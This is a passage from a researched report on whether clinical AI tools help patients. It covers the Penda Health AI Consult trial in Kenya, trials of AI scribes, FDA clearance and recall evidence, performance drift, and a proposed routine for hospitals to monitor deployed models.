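Some of those officers may have had good reasons that a reviewer couldn't see in the record. In the first study, one officer complained of getting red alerts when prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. Following every alert would also have been a mistake, because the physicians judged 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate. Automation bias would make those errors more harmful.

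The trial also offered no incentive to use the tool, so its results are a good guide to what happens when a clinic simply turns the software on, but are less informative about what the tool can do with the kind of coaching Penda used in the first study.

Many patients in primary care would get better whatever the officer did, as Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Some errors do harm only years later. A missed case of high blood pressure, for example, is unlikely to cause a treatment failure within 14 days.

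Measures based on what patients do next can make good care look worse. In the first study, 12.3% of patients who got only appropriate medicines sought care outside Penda, compared with 7.9% of those who got an inappropriate one. Patients who expect an antibiotic for a cold may go elsewhere if the officer correctly refuses. The trial's physicians reviewed each event, which should have limited this problem, but a patient who came back still unwell could count as a failure whether or not the care was good.

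The comparison group may also have learned from the AI. Half of Penda's officers had used it until four days before the trial began, and some of them were probably then assigned to work without it. During the first study, the share of visits in which the software's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, so they seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes. If that improvement lasted after officers lost the tool, it would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

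### How many patients a trial would need

Treatment failure was so rare that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a fall from 2% to 1%. Detecting that fall takes about 2,300 patients per group, by the formula used for MASAI with each rate p in the numerator replaced by the more exact p(1 − p). The adjusted result, if real, would mean a fall of roughly 2.0% to 1.5%. Detecting that takes 7.84 × 0.0344 / 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients per group, and the trial had about 4,700.

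These figures treat every patient as independent, but patients who see the same officer are all affected by that officer's habits. The planners allowed for this by multiplying the number of patients by 1.5. That raises 10,800 to about 16,200 in each group, or some 32,000 in all. At the planned 90 patients per officer, such a trial would need about 360 officers, and Penda has a little over 100.

Having the same officers see more patients wouldn't solve this. The multiplier is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per officer and ρ measures how similar the results of one officer's patients are. A multiplier of 1.5 with 90 patients each implies a ρ of about 0.0056. Each group would then need more than about 61 officers (10,800 × 0.0056), however many patients each one saw, because more patients don't average out the differences between officers. The trial had 52 officers with AI and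 51 without. The 1.5 was a planning assumption, so the true minimum could be higher or lower.

The first study suggests the real effect may be smaller still. If treatment errors caused every failure, and failures fell in proportion to errors, a 13% cut in errors would lower the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.75%. Confirming that would take about 46,000 patients in each group, before allowing for clustering. The effect could be larger if the tool mainly prevents the most dangerous errors, as red alerts are meant to do. Diagnostic errors fell by 31% in visits with a red alert about the diagnosis.

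Deaths and hospital admissions matter most to patients, but they were even rarer, affecting 14 patients with AI and 17 without. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

### AI scribes

An AI scribe records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note for the clinician to edit. Its main promised benefit is saving time, and it gives no medical advice. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation of primary-care visits, a scribe cut documentation time by 69%, but savings in real clinics have been much smaller.

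*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), that randomised 238 physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot scribe, the Nabla scribe, or their usual methods. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a trial at the University of Wisconsin's health system in which 66 practitioners started using a scribe called Abridge in three randomly ordered waves.

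Two further studies were not randomised. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues) compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes at five US academic centres with 6,772 who didn't. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), observers timed nine clinicians in Singapore over 169 consultations.

| Study | Documentation time saved | No significant change in |
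|---|---|---|
| UCLA | 23 seconds a note with Nabla | Time per note with DAX |
| Wisconsin | About 20 minutes a day | After-hours work, once outliers were removed |
| Five US centres | 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours | After-hours work |
| Singapore | 48 seconds a consultation | Length of the consultation |

These results are more consistent than they look. A clinician who saves 16 minutes over eight hours and 20 patients saves 48 seconds per patient. The UCLA saving is smaller partly because physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it averaged a little over a minute in each.

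News reports have inflated some of these figures. 2 Minute Medicine's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time* reported a saving of 16 minutes per visit, when the actual figure was 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Trial Finds Ambient AI Notetaking Reduces Healthcare Practitioner Burnout* reported the Wisconsin saving as 30 minutes a day.

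The UCLA trial also shows why a comparison group matters. According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, physicians using Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds, but physicians without a scribe cut theirs by 18 seconds over the same two months. A before-and-after study of the Nabla group alone would have put the software's saving at 41 seconds, nearly twice the 23-second difference between the groups.

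The saved time has not led to many more appointments. Rotenstein and colleagues estimate that adopting a scribe added 0.49 visits a week, but in the unadjusted figures, visits fell among both adopters and non-adopters, though slightly less among adopters. Savings of under a minute are hard to combine into a free appointment. In Singapore, clinicians seem to have used some of the time to look at their patients, as eye contact rose from 70% of the consultation to 77%.

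Clinicians using scribes report feeling better. At UCLA, burnout scores were about 7% better with either scribe than without one, even though DAX saved no measurable time. In Wisconsin, the share of practitioners reporting high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, but the gain in professional fulfilment wasn't statistically significant, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

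These scores come from surveys of people who knew they had the tool, and the Wisconsin trial accepted only practitioners who were willing to use it, so some of the gain could reflect their enthusiasm. But writing a note from memory while talking to a patient is tiring, and a scribe could make that easier without making it much quicker. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* quotes a senior author of the five-centre study as saying that the time savings are unlikely to explain the whole change in burnout. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that the range of effects expected in a new setting includes no improvement in burnout.

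UCLA physicians reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions and wrong pronouns, and the trial recorded one mild safety event. In Wisconsin, the notes averaged 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy, but a language model appears to have done the grading. In the first Penda study, treatment errors fell by 19% to 22% according to OpenAI's models, but by 13% according to physicians given the same records, so a model may grade AI-assisted notes too favourably.

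### What stronger models could change

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones these studies tested. A stronger model should omit less from a scribe's note, raise fewer unsafe alerts and catch more of what GPT-4o missed. In the first Penda study, staff filed safety reports on three patients for whom AI Consult had failed to suggest a safer course, including a pregnant woman who was given a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

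The case for better models is strongest where no clinician is involved. In a trial led by the University of Oxford and published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, 1,298 people in Britain worked through medical scenarios using either a chatbot or their usual sources, such as an internet search. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reports that the three models, tested alone, identified the condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them identified it in less than 34.5% and did no better than those using other sources. Users often left out important details, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. One person who described the "worst headache ever" was correctly sent to hospital, while another with the same symptoms, who called the headache "terrible", was advised to lie down in a dark room. A model that asked better questions could close part of the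 gap between users' results and those of the models alone, but measuring how much would require a new trial with real users.

At Penda, improving the alerts would probably achieve much less than getting officers to act on them. The physicians judged 92% of the red alerts safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 19.5%. OpenAI argues that the model no longer limits such tools. The company has an interest in saying so, but these figures support it. Still, an alert can be appropriate without being useful. The officer who found the heart murmur told NPR that the suggestions help her about half the time, and officers might act on a larger share of alerts if the model raised only those worth stopping for.

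Even with a stronger model, treatment failure at Penda would be uncommon, so a trial there would still need far more patients than the last one. A benefit would be easier to detect in clinics where more patients do badly. If 6% of treatments failed instead of 2%, a trial could detect a reduction of a quarter with about 3,500 patients per group instead of 10,800, before allowing for clustering. Penda already audits its officers' work and gives them regular feedback, and Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with fewer resources might gain more from the tool.

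## Checking performance and harm after installation

A hospital that has tested a model on its own patients knows how well it worked during the test, but the scanners, patients and software can all change afterwards. Regulators do little later checking for hospitals because they judge most devices once, before sale.

### What market approval shows

FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,195 of 1,247 listed AI devices (96%) that had reached the US market through the FDA's 510(k) process. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, called the predicate, and usually doesn't need a prospective trial. The predicate may have had little clinical testing, so a series of devices can be cleared on very little evidence. New kinds of device with no predicate go through De Novo review, and high-risk devices need premarket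 approval, which does require clinical evidence.

In the European Union, a device needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. For most diagnostic software, an independent body checks the maker's file, which must include a clinical evaluation. The evaluation can often rely on published studies and existing data, so a CE mark doesn't mean the device was tested in a trial. Makers must also keep collecting data after sale. The EU's AI Act will add duties for AI in medical devices, but those had not taken effect by late 2026.

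The FDA's public list reached 1,614 AI-enabled devices in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). None uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). Any language-model tool now helping American clinicians, including the AI scribes, therefore lacks FDA authorisation as a medical device, though many of these tools may not need it. Handler reports that the FDA has signalled looser oversight of some decision-support software, which leaves more of the checking to developers and hospitals.

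The rules are also unfinished. In August, the FDA asked for public comment on how to regulate generative-AI devices, including how to monitor them after sale (FDA, 2026). Its January 2025 guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime is still a draft, which the agency plans to finalise by autumn 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

In the latest count of the evidence behind these devices, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025 and could link only 34 (2.5%) to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results. Three had a trial whose main outcome was something that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently.

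The figure of 34 is almost certainly too low. The team found trials through registration numbers in the FDA's summaries, so it would usually miss a trial that began after clearance. MASAI, for example, began more than two years after the FDA first cleared Transpara. The team found trials for only three of 1,059 radiology devices. But even if ten times as many devices had been tested on patient outcomes as the team found, they would be only about 2% of the total. The study didn't compare AI devices with ordinary ones, so it can't show whether AI devices are worse tested.

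Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices*, reports that 505 of 903 devices (55.9%) had some clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. These studies often test devices on stored cases. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 68.6% of the devices it covers had a retrospective analysis, 8.6% had a formal clinical trial and 22.8% had no clinical testing.

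### How performance drifts

Drift is a change in a model's performance after installation. Replacing a scanner can cause it. In the London mammography study, replacing an older Hologic machine with a newer one could have increased recalls by Google's model by more than two-thirds.

The patients can change too. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic's sepsis model because Covid-19 had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising false alerts. Even if the only change is that the condition becomes rarer, the PPV falls and alerts become less trustworthy, although the model is working exactly as before.

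Software updates are a third cause, whether the maker changes the model or the hospital changes the system that supplies its data. If a laboratory renames a blood test, a model that relied on the old name may receive no value for that test and still return a score. In the US, a maker can agree on a "predetermined change control plan" with the FDA, which sets out the updates it may make without a new submission. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency has been steering makers towards these plans. A hospital still has to find out when an update arrives and whether its old threshold suits the new version.

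### When alerts change the outcomes

A model's own alerts can make its measured accuracy misleading. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ward patients would deteriorate without extra care. In a silent run, where staff can't see the alerts, the model flags 170 patients, 80 of whom deteriorate. The hospital then shows the alerts to staff, who treat all 170 patients and prevent half of the 80 deteriorations. The share of flagged patients who deteriorate falls from 47% to 24%, even though the model flagged the same patients.

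| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged, and deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, and do not deteriorate | 90 | 130 |
| Not flagged, but deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| PPV | 47% | 24% |

The model flagged the same patients both times. It looks worse because the 40 patients it helped save now count as false alarms. If treatment had saved all 80, the measured sensitivity would have been zero.

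Retraining the model on these records could harm patients. The flagged patients deteriorated 47% of the time without treatment and 24% with it. A model retrained on the second figure would rate similar patients as moderate risk. If the hospital's threshold were 30%, the new model would stop flagging them, staff would stop treating them, and the 40 deteriorations now prevented would occur.

The measured PPV can also be too high when a condition's definition depends on clinicians' orders, as some definitions of sepsis do. Suppose treatment prevents no cases, but the alerts prompt those orders for 20 of the 90 patients flagged by mistake, and those 20 then meet the definition. The PPV would rise from 47% to 59%, although the model had not improved.

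Hospitals can largely avoid both errors where the reference standard doesn't depend on what staff do next. For example, a bleed on a head scan is there whether or not the software flags it. For risk scores, the cleanest solution is to hide the alerts for a small, randomly chosen share of patients and measure accuracy on them. Hiding alerts is easy to defend while nobody knows whether they help, but much harder once a trial has shown that they do.

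### Recalls and injury reports

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for all 510(k) devices. Still, about 97% of the devices had no recall in their first year.

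Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This is consistent with weak testing missing faults, but the later study *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* provides weaker support. Among 903 devices, those with no information on clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies (confidence interval 0.84 to 3.52), a difference that could be due to chance.

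Recalls of AI devices are not always caused by a failure of the AI. Lee and colleagues counted 27 recalls for physical or biochemical hazards, which an algorithm is unlikely to have caused. Some devices on their list are whole machines with an AI feature. However, they left out software fixes that makers did not label as recalls.

Reports of injuries are harder to interpret. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, looked at the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the about three years the device was on the market before its maker added AI in 2021. Since then, the agency has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured.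 Two patients who had strokes after damage to a major artery are suing.

That is roughly nine times as many reports a year. More operations could explain some of the rise, but nobody has published how many surgeons used the system in each period. Publicity can also prompt reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misplaced the instruments. That may be separate from the AI's functions, which the company described as identifying anatomy and planning a path. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

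Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's AI list, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. One alleged that a prenatal ultrasound tool, Sonio Detect, labelled fetal structures as the wrong body parts. Its owner said the report did not indicate a safety issue. Another 16 reports alleged that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one event.

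These reports can point to a problem worth investigating, but they can't establish its cause or how common it is. The FDA cautions against using them alone to assign blame. They also miss the most likely kind of AI error, because a doctor who overlooks a cancer that the software also overlooked has no reason to report a malfunction. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, an analysis of the reports on about 950 devices, concludes that the reporting system is insufficient for judging whether AI devices are safe and effective.

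The FDA has also lost some of the people who could follow up on a warning. Agency insiders told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main technical unit were laid off or left in early 2025, and two former employees said some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The health department says it applies the same rigorous standards as before and is still recruiting.

### Pilots that never become routine

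Many tools have no lasting effect, good or bad, because hospitals stop using them. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), written for a meeting hosted by the American Medical Association, estimates that about 60% of clinical AI pilots never reach sustained use and that only 15% to 25% of clinical departments move from evaluation to routine use.

Both figures come from a single linked article, and the estimate is given without the number of pilots behind it. The society also repeats the claim that AI doubled the thrombectomy rate at 26 English hospitals without mentioning that the rate rose elsewhere too, so its headline figures deserve some caution. A pilot that ends isn't necessarily a failure either, since the hospital may have been right to drop a poor tool.

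The society's explanation is more persuasive than its percentage. Tools fail when they need manual data entry, disrupt existing routines or depend on scattered records. One example is the Tricorder trial of an AI stethoscope, in 205 British general practices with about 1.5 million patients. *From AI hype to measurable clinical impact* (2026), Elsevier's account of a meeting of European health leaders, reports that the trial found no meaningful rise in diagnoses of heart disease. Five practices took 35% of all readings, and the stethoscope did not connect directly to patients' records. Diagnoses did rise among the roughly 12,500 patients whose doctors used it, but doctors may have chosen patients they already suspected of having heart disease.

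AI imaging tools have been slow to reach patients even when funded. NHS England put £21 million into AI for chest scans at 66 hospital trusts. University College London researchers who followed the programme found that contracts took four to ten months longer than planned. In June 2025, 18 months after the contracts were due, 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools on patients.

Cost is another reason to stop. Annual spending on radiology AI ranges from €20,000 for one application in a small centre to as much as €2 million for a large deployment, according to Elsevier's account. Amine Korchi, a radiologist at the meeting, had no doubt that AI improves diagnosis but said the efficiency gains that paying institutions want had not appeared.

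### A workable monitoring routine

For every case, a hospital should log the model's version and threshold, the scanner or data source, the score, whether staff saw an alert, and what they did. Without a record of the version and scanner, nobody can later work out what changed. Abulibdeh and colleagues recommend strict versioning, drift detection and predefined triggers for re-validation. The intervals below are a reasonable starting point, not an official standard.

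| What to check | How often | What should trigger action |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged, and share of inputs missing or rejected | Weekly | A figure outside the range seen in the silent run: investigate, and pause if nobody can explain it within days |
| Share of alerts that clinicians accept | Monthly | A sharp change in either direction: review a sample of cases |
| A random sample, including unflagged patients, against the reference standard | Quarterly | Sensitivity or PPV below a minimum set before go-live: pause |
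| Changes to the model, scanner or records system | Every time | Hide the output and re-score a sample before restarting |
| Injuries and near misses | As they happen | A serious injury in which the output may have played a part: pause |

The weekly check is crude but fast, and it needs no reference standard. Suppose a clinic reads 1,000 mammograms a week on the older Hologic machine, where Google's model flags 6.3%. Chance alone would almost always keep the weekly number of flags between 40 and 86. If the clinic switched to the newer machine, the model would flag about 109, so the clinic would notice the change in the first week.

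A loss of sensitivity takes much longer to detect. With six cancers per 1,000 women, the same clinic sees about six a week. It would need to see about 85 cancers, which would take 14 weeks, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80%. Some missed cancers would not surface for a year or more. Small clinics should therefore pool their quarterly samples. The Indian eye-screening programme's quarterly samples show that this is feasible on a large scale.

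One named clinician should be able to pause the tool the same day without asking the vendor. A small group, including someone from the department and someone who understands the data, can then decide when to restart it. At the Elsevier meeting, participants said responsibility for AI often falls to whoever is willing to take it. Masood Nazir, an NHS medical director, said colleagues stay away because they fear the blame.

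Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that American provider groups are lobbying the FDA to give makers more of that responsibility, arguing that makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. That is probably right for the model itself, since a maker can compare results across many hospitals. But only the hospital can see what its staff did with an alert and what happened to the patient.

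The hospital also needs a plan for working without the tool. A screening programme that has used AI to drop most second readings can't safely pause the AI unless enough radiologists are available to resume those readings.

### How much evidence to wait for

Many people who run hospital technology think that demanding a trial of every tool would do patients more harm than good. Matea Deliu, a chief clinical information officer in the NHS, told the Elsevier meeting that she would never deploy anything if she waited for every start-up to produce rigorous evidence. "I have a big problem in my hospital that I need to fix", she said. Attendees preferred to deploy tools, monitor them and adjust.

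Waiting delays the benefits of a tool that works. MASAI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening. A programme that screens a million women a year and waits two years for the interval-cancer results would detect about 2,800 fewer cancers at screening, though some of those cancers would never have caused harm.

The Australian company Harrison.ai similarly asked the FDA to let makers that already held a clearance sell some new radiology AI without another review, in return for monitoring it after sale. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company argues that the United States could be short of 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks. It blames regulation for this low use.

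The FDA denied Harrison.ai's exemption request in April 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. RSNA, the radiology society, had objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones. The refusal seems right, because injury reports and recalls reveal little and the proposal relied on monitoring after sale, currently the weakest kind of checking.

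Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg, who study machine learning in health care, argue in an April 2026 Nature Medicine article that most studies of clinical AI measure how algorithms perform on stored or tightly controlled data, and that few measure whether patients do better (summarised in Becker's Hospital Review, *Viewpoint: Is AI actually improving care outcomes?*). They partly blame research funding that rewards novelty. ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026) reports Wiens's view that hospitals have adopted some clinical AI tools too quickly and with too little scrutiny.

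Monitoring can show that a model still flags the same cancers as last year, but not whether finding them helps patients. Computer-aided detection for mammograms would probably have passed weekly checks of its flags throughout the years when it failed to make American screening more accurate.

Running a trial of every tool is also unrealistic. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose outcome trials with at least 2,000 patients after clearance, but the Kenyan trial of AI Consult enrolled 9,691 and was still too small to determine whether patients did better. For rare outcomes, trials of 2,000 would mostly be inconclusive, and the maker would often have already replaced the version of the software being tested.

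Hospitals can often get better evidence, without delaying anyone, by choosing at random who gets a tool first, as the Houston stroke hospitals largely did. The 66 English trusts were going to start using chest-scan AI at different times anyway, so NHS England could have assigned their planned start dates at random and compared time to diagnosis at early and late trusts. Contract delays would have weakened the comparison, but it would still have been better evidence than a simple before-and-after study.
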